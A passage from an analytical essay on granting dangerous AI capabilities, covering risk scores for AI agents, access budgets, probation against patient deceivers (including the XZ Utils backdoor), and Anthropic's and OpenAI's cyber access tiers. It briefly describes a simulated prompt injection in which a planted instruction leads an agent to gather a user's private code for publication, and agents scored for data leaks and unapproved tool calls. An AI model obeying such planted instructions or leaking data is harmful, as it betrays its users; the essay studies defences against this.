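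How quickly an agent regains points matters as much as how many it loses. If it regained one point a day, the agent in the table would leave the blocked bucket after three days without an incident, even though it had leaked data three times. A slower rate would keep it blocked for longer, but would also prolong the block on an agent that lost its points through a false alarm.

A score that updates quickly does not guarantee quick changes in access either. KYA shows operators a separate tally of recent misbehaviour, but the gates that allow or block actions do not use it, because Quadri did not want past misbehaviour to stop legitimate work later. That is a reasonable worry, but it means a person has to read the tally and act on it.

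### Whether the numbers mean anything

The most serious objection to score-based access is that nobody has the data to set the weights. A bank can check its credit scores against millions of loans, some of which default, but whoever grants dangerous capabilities sees very few proven thefts. Because thefts are so rare, many alarms are also false. Quadri set KYA's default weights from published guidance, simulated attacks and expert judgement. Quadri does not claim that they are the best ones, and calls calibration against real data the most important remaining work.

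The choice of weights can change which set of violations counts as worse. KYA's misbehaviour tally adds up *w* × log₂(1 + *c*) for each kind of violation, where *c* is the number of violations and *w* is the weight. Quadri writes that one leak plus one unapproved tool call therefore counts for more than ten unapproved tool calls. If both weights are 1, the totals are 2 and about 3.5, so the ten tool calls count for more. Quadri's claim holds only if a leak weighs more than about two and a half times as much as an unapproved tool call.

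The formula in *Compliance as a Trust Metric* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) is sensible but can underrate a quick theft of data. It scores how badly an organisation has broken a rule by the number of records affected, the time from the first violation to the last, and the number of data fields involved. It puts each measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes their weighted geometric mean, so that a low value on any one lowers the whole score and trivial incidents count for little. With equal weights and a time scale of one day, a violation that lasts three days can score up to 0.98, but copying the entire database in one minute scores at most 0.09.

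Cheng and colleagues concede that their probabilities are guesses. They reply, fairly, that all access decisions are guesses, including clearances, and that a formula at least makes the guess explicit. They also argue that it is enough to rank accesses correctly, since experience can improve the probabilities later. A correct ranking is enough to decide which of two requests is riskier, but a budget adds risks together, so the probabilities themselves have to be roughly right. In their example tables, even the most trusted reader has a 4.7% chance of leaking the least sensitive document. If that were true and each reading were independent, such a reader would probably leak something within 15 documents.

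Parkinson and colleagues have a better answer, which is to make fewer things depend on the risk score. They propose giving AI agents budgets, and each minute that an agent holds extra permissions uses up part of its budget. This limits how much extra access the agent can hold over a given period, whatever the rates, although the limit is less useful if the rates are poorly set.

They illustrate this with a simulated attack. An agent is summarising problem reports for a public software project when it reads a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent begins requesting private code repositories, one a minute. Each request raises the charge for the next, and the total charge climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute until the agent has access to eight repositories and its budget cannot cover a ninth. It cannot publish the eight because a fixed rule forbids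 any session, whatever its budget, from combining untrusted input, private data and a channel to the outside world. Parkinson and colleagues accept that a budget limits exposure, not harm, because a disclosure can take seconds. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* raises the same problem, that malicious users may do their damage before any precaution takes effect. A running estimate therefore seems safest inside fixed limits on the worst outcomes. Cheng and colleagues also used theirs this way, since programs in their prototype still had to obey the rules against reading up and writing down.

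### Budgets and the people who spend them

Budgets have further problems when the recipients are people. Parkinson and colleagues' review of earlier schemes found recurring worries that staff would be burdened by constantly deciding what was worth using their allowance on, and that people would use up whatever was left before it expired. An analyst with 80 tokens left on 30 December might well open files out of curiosity. A budget that refills gradually would reduce this temptation, though people whose budgets were full would still have no reason to save.

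The usual alternative is to have a person approve each exception, but this check can also fail. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Some of those requests surely deserved approval, but reviewers who approve that many may have stopped reading them.

### Explanations, appeals and discrimination

Risk scores can be made transparent. KYA's weights are public, and the system keeps the factors behind each risk rating of an agent. Wu and Konstantinidis use written logical rules so that an auditor can trace a score back to particular events. An adjudicator's judgement is harder to analyse. But explanations also help attackers. Parkinson and colleagues note that a thief can tell from a high price which files are valuable. They suggest showing only rough price bands, which would hide some of this information from everyone,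 including legitimate users.

Appeals are more awkward with a score than with a clearance, because there is no single decision to contest and the score may have changed several times before anyone hears the case. It would make more sense to let recipients contest the events behind the score. If the last leak in the table turned out to be a false alarm, the agent's score would go from 12 back to 22, and the agent would no longer be blocked. But an appeal could not settle whether a leak should take off 6 points instead of 10, because nobody has the data to answer that.

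A score can also discriminate without using race or nationality. *Frictionless Authentication Systems* (2018) says such systems often consider a user's location, time zone and hours of work. A tester in Manila who works for a client in Texas could look suspicious on all three every day. Fixed rules can also discriminate this way, since ODNI's guidelines treat foreign influence as a concern and many honest applicants have family abroad. An advantage of scores is that a grantor can rerun them without a suspect input and see who would gain access. However, wrongful refusals leave little trace, so the grantor can compare how often it refused each group but not how often those refusals were mistaken.

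### Where it is in use and what people have measured

Companies have sold risk-based access for years, mainly to control who signs in to business systems. *Frictionless Authentication Systems* lists products from SecureAuth, RSA, CA Technologies and ForgeRock, and criticizes the approach for often depending on weighted scores or "meaningless user-defined risk thresholds". A rough score is more tolerable for sign-ins because the system can ask for a second proof of identity when the risk looks high, and a mistake delays an honest user by perhaps a minute. Mistakenly giving someone access to an exploit-writing model could do far more harm.

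The evidence for the more ambitious designs comes mostly from prototypes and simulations. Cheng and colleagues showed that their method could run by building it into an experimental IBM system for analysing data streams. Wu and Konstantinidis tested theirs on invented hospital records. Quadri reports that KYA detected 89% of 1,200 simulated attacks, which is useful evidence about detection but does not establish that an agent with a score of 37 is more likely to cause harm than one with a score of 47. To test that, a grantor would have to record scores for many recipients and later count how many at each level had misused their access. It would also have to let some low scorers keep their access, because once it cuts a recipient off, it can't find out whether the score was right.

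## The case for access earned through a record, and the problem of patient deceivers

Giving new recipients a little access and watching what they do with it is a less risky way to learn about them. People already do this in ordinary life. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) gives the example of a professor in a new city who has a dentist do a minor procedure before any major work.

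Starting with limited access limits the damage a bad recipient can do before being found out. Economists have also argued that it can lead bad recipients to reveal themselves, a stronger claim that depends on how quickly access grows.

### Why a bad recipient might strike early

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They choose together how much is at stake, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) found that two good partners can reach lasting cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at first. Watson's examples include arms treaties, in which countries usually agree to disarm in phases because if one side cheated on a huge agreement, the result would be disastrous for the other.

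A grant of access is more one-sided, since the grantor sets the level and only the recipient knows its own intentions. Hua and Watson (2022) study this case in *Starting small in project choice*. In each period, a principal chooses a level of trust between 0 and 1, and an agent then cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both in proportion to the level. Betrayal gives the agent a larger payoff, also in proportion to the level, but hurts the principal and ends the relationship. An agent who gains more from betraying than from cooperating forever will eventually betray, and the principal can influence only the timing.

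A deceptive agent compares the gain from betraying the principal now with the gain from waiting for a higher level of access. If the level is about to jump, the agent gains more by waiting. The principal therefore has to raise the level slowly enough to make early betrayal more attractive than waiting.

A simplified case gives an idea of how slowly. It is only an illustration, and it ignores whatever the recipient earns from honest use while it waits. Suppose a bad recipient values a gain next period at *d* times the same gain now, and access grows by a factor *g* each period. At access level *L*, striking now is worth *L* and striking next period is worth *dgL*. The recipient strikes now only if

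*g* ≤ 1/*d*

At the fastest growth that meets this condition, going from 1% of full access to 100% takes ln 100 / ln(1/*d*) periods.

| *d* | Fastest growth per period | Periods from 1% to full access | If a period is a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 7 | 7 months |
| 0.8 | 25% | 21 | under 2 years |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 90 | 7½ years |
| 0.99 | 1% | 459 | 38 years |

If access grows faster than this, the trial reveals much less. Suppose access triples each period, from 1% to 3%, 9%, 27% and 81%, and then rises to 100%. A recipient with *d* = 0.5 gains by waiting until access reaches 81%, which is worth more to it than half of 100%. It therefore behaves perfectly for four periods and strikes in the fifth.

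Reviewing recipients more often doesn't shorten the process, because someone who discounts next month by 5% discounts next week by only about 1%. Starting at 10% would halve the wait, but a recipient that struck immediately would do ten times as much damage.

Hua and Watson's model includes the earnings from honest use, which slow the process further. If a betrayal is worth *x* periods of honest use at the same level, the limit on growth falls from 1/*d* to (1 − 1/*x*)/*d*. With *d* = 0.95 and *x* = 40, access can grow by only 2.6% a period, and reaching full access takes about 178 periods instead of 90. But at the same *d*, a recipient whose betrayal is worth less than 20 periods of honest use would rather never betray, so generous terms can keep a tempted recipient honest.

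### What a slow start is worth to the grantor

Hua and Watson find that when good agents are rare enough, no trust is possible if the principal must choose between full trust and none. Starting gradually makes trust possible however rare good agents are.

Suppose 90% of applicants are bad. An honest recipient with full access produces a benefit of 1 each period, and a bad one does harm of 20 once. The grantor values a benefit next period at 0.95 times the same benefit now, so an honest recipient is worth 20 in total. Giving everyone full access immediately would produce an average loss of 16 per applicant (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 20 = −16).

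Now suppose the grantor starts at 1% and the bad applicants have *d* = 0.5. They strike in the first period, causing an average loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 per applicant. The honest ones reach full access after seven periods and are worth about 15 each, or 1.5 averaged over all applicants, so the scheme's net gain is about 1.3 per applicant.

If the bad applicants have *d* = 0.95, the honest ones need 90 periods to reach full access and are worth only about 1.1 each. The scheme then gains 0.11 per applicant and still loses 0.18. The grantor could break even by starting at about one five-thousandth of full access, but honest recipients would then need about 166 periods, and few would bother.

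The model also assumes that the principal notices a betrayal. Trenchant promoted Peter Williams while he was stealing from it. If a recipient can steal a little without anyone noticing, a low starting level of access limits each theft, but the thefts don't appear in the recipient's record.

### Keeping to the schedule

A grantor may also find it hard to stick to its own plan. Hua and Watson describe a plan in which every bad agent betrays in the first period, while the level takes 30 periods to reach its maximum. After a clean first period, the principal knows the agent is good and has no reason to make both of them wait. But if a bad agent expects the principal to raise the level early, it will behave well in the first period too, so the plan no longer works.

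They therefore look for plans that the principal would never want to change midway. Under these plans, the level rises gradually to its maximum, and the agents with the most to gain from betrayal betray first. Similarly, in Watson's two earlier papers, bad partners reveal themselves quickly under the best arrangements but more slowly when the partners can renegotiate.

A company that publishes minimum waiting periods and refuses to waive them would have some of the commitment that this requires. Earned access can share this advantage of fixed rules. A capable deceiver will look like one of the most promising newcomers, for whom the pressure to make exceptions will be strongest.

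### Tests with students

Gradual trust does not always help. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) had 684 students play games in which a sender decided how far to trust a receiver, who could then return the trust or profit by abusing it. Some senders could choose no, low, medium or high trust, while others could choose only no trust or high trust. After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing another.

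The researchers scored joint earnings from 0 (no trust at all) to 1 (full cooperation in every round). In the riskiest version, three of the eight receivers were computers programmed to always abuse trust, and senders gained relatively little from cooperation. Groups with gradual options scored 0.13 in this version, while all-or-nothing groups scored 0.01. In the least risky version, the gradual groups did worse, scoring 0.33 against 0.46. There was no clear difference in the two intermediate versions.

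Starting small helps when trusting is very risky, because people who can't start small don't start at all. When the risk is lower, most people would have trusted fully anyway, so a cautious start only delays the gains. A company might therefore make newcomers earn access to a model that writes exploits, but give them immediate access to one that sorts known bugs. The students were playing for about €33 each, so the exact figures are weak evidence about recipients with established careers or government backing.

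A trial can also be too small to reveal much. Andreoni and colleagues had players divide a fixed total of stakes between two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Pairs earned most when they played for about 40% of the total in the first round and 60% in the second, and players tended to settle near that division. If almost everything depends on the second round, players give up so little by cooperating in the first that their cooperation is weak evidence of what they will do next. Similarly, a testing firm that handles one harmless file correctly gives the grantor little reason to trust it with an exploit.

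### Newcomers' dues

A bad record deters people only if they can't discard it. In 1998 The New York Times reported on a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members discovered the lies and expelled her, she moved on to other groups with new stories. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses her case to introduce a model of what happens when people can freely change their names.

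In the model, strangers meet at random each period to play a prisoner's dilemma. After each period, a fixed share leave and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous period, and almost everyone cooperates. If players can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. The others can deter this by treating newcomers worse than established players, so that starting again leaves the cheat worse off. Friedman and Resnick call this treatment "paying dues."

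Dues are wasteful because most newcomers have done nothing wrong. If a share *α* of the players leaves each period, dues reduce average payoffs by *α*/(2 − *α*), which is about 5% when a tenth of the players leave. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does substantially better.

In their model, a period of low-stakes dealings wastes more than dues that pass something of value to established members. A grantor could therefore ask newcomers to do useful work, such as fixing known flaws, instead of making them wait.

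An entry fee could replace dues, but people differ in how much money matters to them. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a wealthy player cares about a given sum a hundredth as much as a poor one. Cheating once gains a player 1 unit, so a fee has to be at least 100 to deter the wealthy. A poor player expects to gain only about 10 from taking part, so will stay out. A foreign intelligence service resembles the wealthy player, and a volunteer who maintains free software resembles the poor one.

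Their preferred remedy is to give each person a single identifier that they can never replace. The person can still use a pseudonym, because the body that issues the identifiers can certify one without learning which it is. Newcomers who accept such an identifier no longer need to pay dues, since they can't shed a bad reputation. However, someone could collect several identifiers by borrowing other people's identities.

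Governments already know the identities of the people they clear for secrets, so they have little need for this kind of dues. Companies and software agents are easier to replace with new ones. Anthropic's requirement that a testing firm's registration be at least a year old works partly as dues, because a firm that loses its access can't return under a new name the next week. If KYA blocked an agent at 12 points and its owner could register it again under another name, the agent would start at 50.

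### Graduated driver licensing

Graduated driver licensing is among the best-measured probationary schemes. It usually has three stages. A learner drives only with a supervisor. In the intermediate stage the new driver may drive alone, but typically not late at night or with several teenage passengers. A full licence removes these limits. New Zealand adopted such a scheme in 1987, and US states followed from the mid-1990s.

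*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviews 34 studies of these schemes for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. Crash rates fell wherever researchers had measured them, with a median first-year fall of about 15% among 16-year-olds. The studies mostly compared crash rates before and after a law changed, so other changes in driving may explain part of the fall.

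The rates were also per head of population, so fewer crashes could mean either better driving or less driving. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010), in *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure*, concluded that the US schemes worked mainly by reducing how much teenagers drove. They found no sign that drivers who had been through a scheme drove better afterwards. This is a modest result for schemes meant to produce experienced drivers, though keeping inexperienced people out of dangerous situations still prevents deaths.

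*Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared fatal crashes across all US states from 1986 to 2007. The strongest licensing programmes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12% more among 18-year-olds. Across ages 16 to 19 combined, there was no clear difference.

Some teenagers may have put off getting a licence until 18, when most states no longer applied the restrictions, and then started driving alone with little practice. Others may have gone through the stages but learned less from supervised driving than they would have alone. If the first explanation is right, the rules have a gap, because newcomers can skip probation by waiting. New Jersey partly closes this gap by applying its restrictions to most new drivers under 21.

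A later, more reassuring analysis, *Graduated driver licensing and motor vehicle crashes involving teenage drivers* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), pooled earlier studies by age and found about a fifth fewer crashes at 16, slightly fewer at 17 and no clear change at 18. Much of its evidence concerned crashes of every severity, so it does not rule out an increase in fatal crashes at 18. The harm at 18 is less certain than the benefit at 16, which is well supported.

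These results are mostly about competence rather than intent, since hardly anyone drives carefully for a year in order to crash once fully licensed. Businesses that start small with a new partner are often testing competence too. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies buyers who place a trial order to learn whether a supplier in a developing country can manage a large one.

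### The enemy who waits

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses how someone with uncertain motives becomes credible through reliable behaviour, and when they benefit from exploiting that reputation. In one version, as Hua and Watson describe it, the importance of each dealing varies at random. A hidden enemy can be helpful in minor dealings and wait for one important enough to justify losing its reputation.

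A second simplified case shows when an enemy might steal. Suppose each job's value to a thief is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a thief who steals once gets no more jobs. The thief should steal when the current job is worth more than the discounted value of waiting for a better one. That means stealing from the first job worth more than about 27 if *d* = 0.5, or about 72 if *d* = 0.95.

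Until such a job arrives, the patient thief's record looks the same as an honest worker's. After twenty clean jobs worth less than 72 each, the grantor would still put the chance that a worker is this kind of thief at 2%, the starting estimate in the earlier example. The grantor would learn something only from jobs big enough to tempt the thief, which are the jobs the grantor least wants to risk.

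Some enemies are even harder to expose early. In Hua and Watson's model, a betrayal at 1% of full access brings 1% of the full gain, so there is always some reason to betray early. But a spy who wants one particular secret gains nothing from stealing a lesser one, and so has no reason to act before reaching that secret, however fast or slowly access grows.

### XZ Utils

The history of XZ Utils, free data-compression software that comes with most versions of Linux, shows how this can happen. Russ Cox, a programmer, set out the events in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the software for years without pay. In 2021 somebody calling themselves Jia Tan opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that October sent the project a first small improvement.

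Jia Tan kept making useful contributions. In 2022 several people with almost no history in the project complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that he had been struggling with his mental health, that the work was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and was publishing new versions soon afterwards.

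In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor, which could have given an attacker control of affected computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it about five weeks later, after noticing that remote logins on a test machine took roughly half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux, but within months it would probably have been in versions that companies and governments rely on.

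Jia Tan had earned trust through more than two years of real work. Requiring such work from newcomers deters people who plan to cheat repeatedly under new names, but Jia Tan needed only one name and one success. The people who complained to Collin were probably part of the deception, in which case Jia Tan's reputation rested partly on fake references.

The steps were also very uneven. At first Collin could review whatever Jia Tan sent in, and a year or so later Jia Tan could publish a version for a large part of the world's servers. Most deceivers would wait for a step that large before striking. A project with more maintainers could have added a stage in which Jia Tan prepared new versions and somebody else approved them. Collin had nobody else to ask, which was presumably one reason the project made a good target.

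### What delay and outside checks can add

Defenders of earned access can fairly point out that the attack took a lot of work. About 28 months passed between Jia Tan's first contribution and the backdoor, and that work was wasted when one curious engineer found it. Without probation, the attacker could have tried again the following week. Delay is especially useful when what the attacker wants to steal loses value over time, as an exploit does once people have installed the fix.

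But a well-funded attacker can prepare several identities at once. If ten of them each need 28 months and start at even intervals, one becomes ready about every three months after the initial wait. The attacker has to do ten times as much work if the dues require skilled work, but almost no extra work if they require only waiting. Limiting each person to one identity would stop a lone criminal from doing this, but a government can recruit ten people or issue ten passports.

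The delay also hurts honest recipients. A small testing firm that had to wait 28 months for a useful model might lose its clients in the meantime, while an intelligence service could carry on as before.

The more promising reply is to combine the record with evidence the recipient does not control, such as an identity check, a second person's review or an outsider's tests. Suppose an independent check would catch 60% of deceivers and wrongly flag 5% of honest recipients. If a recipient passes, the odds that they are a deceiver fall to about 42% of their previous value (0.40/0.95). The grantor's estimate of the probability of deception would drop from 2% to about 0.9%, even if the clean record had not changed it.

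Such checks can also shorten the probation. In the first illustration, *d* measured only impatience, but a deceiver who might be exposed before striking has another reason to hurry. Without checks, a deceiver with *d* = 0.99 a month could be drawn out only by a schedule lasting 38 years. If checks have a 10% chance of exposing the deceiver each month, *d* falls to 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891. Access could then grow by 12% a month, and honest recipients would reach the top in about 40 months.

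That calculation does not apply to the spy who gains nothing by striking early, though monthly checks with the same odds would still expose such a spy within a year about 72% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the recipient can't interfere with the checks, but Williams was able to interfere with them at Trenchant.

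## How AI companies grant cyber and biological capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for outside evidence, such as identity documents and business registrations, before they give anyone a model that writes exploits on request. Both use a few fixed tiers, monitor what recipients do afterwards, and can end their access based on what they find. Neither company has published a rule for moving recipients to a higher tier for good conduct.

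### How the programmes developed in 2026

OpenAI started with Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot for a wide range of users that it introduced on 5 February 2026. The pilot combined identity checks with automated monitors for suspicious activity. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, for defensive work on their own and open-source software. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), more than 40 other organisations got access at the launch, and roughly 150 more on 2 June. Anthropic did not name the organisations in either of these additional groups.

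OpenAI argued against such a short list. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that the company's plan rejected both unrestricted release and access for only a few selected organisations. OpenAI had a commercial reason to criticise a competitor's approach, though its argument could still be right.

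The two programmes have since become more alike. Security teams complained that even the specialised models refused too much, and OpenAI loosened them twice. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes an update in June, and a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, followed in August. The new model completed 95.0% of advanced requests in the test described earlier, up from 57.3% for its predecessor.

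Along with that model, OpenAI introduced two vetted tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. A few days earlier it had delayed another model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In October Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. It put existing Glasswing members in the highest tier and did not ask them to qualify again for its current models.

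### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic set out these rules for the three tiers:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
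| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof of security testing work | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of what the Red Team tier blocks |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The evidence required for the Red Team tier depends on the type of applicant. An established testing firm needs only one recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without one has to supply the registration, certificates and references described earlier. A company's in-house team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For the Specialized tier, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation.

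Approval covers work on the recipient's own systems. A penetration-testing firm attacks its clients' systems, so it needs a second approval before it can use the model for that work. Usually, the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only finished reports that staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week. A firm that uses the model for clients without the second approval can lose its place in the programme. No firm can yet get approval for a product that lets its customers prompt the model themselves.

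Anthropic retains data in every tier to look for misuse, and can narrow or withdraw a grant at its sole discretion. Organisations already exempt from data retention for certain models can use the programme without having their data retained. The exemption protects their confidential work, but presumably leaves Anthropic with less evidence if one of them becomes unreliable.

A refused applicant can try again after seven days. Anthropic can change the requirements for everyone in a tier at once. From 15 December 2026, Defense users will need a phishing-resistant sign-in method and will no longer be able to use long-lived access keys.

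### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak has three levels: standard access, Blue for defensive work, and Red for penetration testing and exploit development. What each level allows depends on the model, as OpenAI explains in its programme rules:

| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals |
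| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue if they are adults with a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key. Red is for organisations, with a few exceptions. In August OpenAI described both levels as available to approved individuals, so its rules have since become stricter.

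The separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber creates a fourth level in practice. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says organisations connecting their own software to this model must, by default, list the network addresses they will connect from. Someone who stole an access key would then also need to get into the organisation's network.

A Blue user gets the same safeguards as the general public on OpenAI's newest models. The user's tier has not changed since August, but it has become less useful as better models came out. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals for Blue users of Astra. Until it does, a Blue user has to choose between a stronger model and a more permissive one.

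Approval takes effect only once an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, users then switch it on for the requests that need it, so a programmer who mostly fixes web pages can do that work under the usual safeguards. This divides access more finely than the three levels suggest, although the recipient controls the division and OpenAI's trust in the recipient stays the same.

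### Which parts are tiered, scored or earned

| Feature | Type |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's three tiers and OpenAI's three levels | Tiered |
| Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber or for client work | Tiered |
| Limits of 75 and 25 users | Tiered |
| Automated filters that judge requests | Closest to score-based, but they judge a request and leave the recipient's tier alone |
| Withdrawal after a violation | Responsive, but at the company's discretion, with no published score |
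| Certificates, a year-old registration, credits for finding flaws | Earned, but outside the programme |
| Ordinary usage limits for API customers | Earned through payment and time |

The last row concerns customers who connect their own software to a model through an API. AI companies commonly raise these customers' usage limits as they spend more and their accounts get older, which mainly rewards a record of paying bills. Higher limits don't change which requests the model will answer, but they still matter for safety, because an attacker who can run a thousand copies of an agent can search far more networks than one who can run ten.

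In the cyber programmes, users move up a tier by applying again. A Defense user can apply for a higher tier, but Anthropic's list of evidence does not include the user's conduct in the lower one. OpenAI tells organisations not to assume that they qualify for Red because they have Blue. Reviewers at either company may well privately consider an applicant's past use, but applicants can't rely on that. Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers, however long they have behaved well.

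A testing firm with Defense access could reach the Red Team tier indirectly, by using the model to find a flaw, reporting it, and receiving a public credit. That credit meets the tier's evidence requirement for an established firm, though it doesn't guarantee approval. Mosk counted 1,649 teams and organisations with at least one credit since January 2024, so the requirement isn't especially exclusive, and AI is making it easier to meet. A credit does show that a firm reported a flaw it could have sold, but a firm planning one large theft could easily give up one flaw.

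The companies have a reasonable defence for leaving out promotion. Good conduct in a defensive tier is weak evidence of good intent, because a patient deceiver would also behave well, and it is little evidence of skill at offensive work. The case for promotion is stronger for a capable volunteer who has no certificates or accreditation. A record of careful work would help to show the volunteer's competence, and Anthropic often already has the data.

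### Sudden losses of access

Anthropic counts every administrator of an organisation towards the limit of 75 or 25 users. If the organisation exceeds the limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all of its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

The penalty is large compared with the added risk. At the one-in-a-thousand risk per person used earlier, the chance of at least one leak would be 7.2% with 75 people and 7.3% with 76. The firm can fix the problem by removing one person, so the loss may last only minutes, but it would be much more serious if it happened while the team was responding to an attack. Anthropic could avoid this by blocking the 76th user without affecting the other 75.

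Some OpenAI users have described losing access in ways that were harder to reverse. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that their Blue access disappeared after more than a month. According to the user, support staff blamed a technical fault and advised applying again, but the new check found the account ineligible. Support then said it could not restore the earlier result. Two other people in the thread reported losing access at about the same time, but didn't say OpenAI had confirmed a fault in their cases.

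Other threads contain similar complaints. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user with a Korean identity card reported failing a preliminary check and said support would not reveal the criteria. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user reported losing access after renewing a subscription and being unable to restart verification.

These are users' own accounts, from a forum that people mostly visit when something has gone wrong, so they don't show how common the problem is. OpenAI may also have had a good reason for a new refusal and not shared it. But the accounts fit OpenAI's published rule that individuals who lose approval because their security settings lapse must verify their identity again. If the second check is as strict as the first and ignores everything since, a month of responsible use won't protect a user from a mistaken result.

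### The case for verified access, in biology and beyond

Approval for cyber work does not include access to biological capabilities. Anthropic's programme changes only its cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester at the highest tier faces the same biological restrictions as anyone else. OpenAI has launched a separate trusted-access programme, Rosalind Biodefense, for biological defence.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues in detail for verifying users and takes most of its examples from biology. A vaccine researcher may need to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so may someone trying to alter the virus to escape the immune system. A model can look for clues about the user's purpose in the conversation, but the user may have lied. An identity check or a biosafety certificate is harder to fake.

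Wybitul proposes sorting answers into categories by risk:

- Basic knowledge would stay open to everyone.
- Laboratory protocols for gene editing would require proof of identity, which commercial services can check for under $2 per person.
- Answers about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate.

The provider would classify each answer while the model wrote it and check whether the user had the right credential. If the classifier was unsure, the provider could allow the answer but record it for review.

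This could help with both kinds of error. If a provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing and get a way to gain access. Wybitul argues that this need not reduce safety if the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries. That condition is hard to meet, since Peter Williams of Trenchant, for example, would have passed any check of identity and qualifications.

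Preventing false grants is more disruptive, because the provider has to restrict some answers that are now freely available. Attackers can split a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones and combine the answers. To stop them, a provider would have to require credentials for those questions too. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, while one existing set of safety filters wrongly refuses about 0.5%. Most people would never notice the rule, but a virologist would run into it constantly until verified.

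Wybitul acknowledges that the scheme would link people's real names to their questions, creating a surveillance risk, and that some countries don't issue the necessary certificates. Providers could approve researchers from those countries by hand in the meantime. The proposal is mainly tiered, but it also allows graduated restrictions on users who repeatedly break the rules.

Beyond preventing misuse, a developer can use verification to give defenders better tools than attackers can get, a strategy known as differential access. The developer would promote weak models widely, manage access to stronger ones, and limit the most dangerous ones to a few recipients. When choosing recipients, it would consider how securely they could use a model and how many other people their work protects. A company that makes an operating system would therefore get priority over one that only uses it.

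Supporters of this strategy also argue that refusing everyone is dangerous, because foreign governments may build or steal similar models and defenders who have never used one would be unprepared. But the strategy favours organisations that are already secure. A water utility or a rural hospital may need the most help and be the least able to qualify. A qualified firm could run the model for such organisations, as Anthropic's arrangement for client work allows.

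### What Project Glasswing changed

Mosk's study offers the best evidence so far on whether such selective access helps defenders. It counts the software flaws that became public in each firm's products every month. It mainly compares 13 firms with Mythos Preview (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025.

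The study compares how much each group changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after it. In symbols:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access + error

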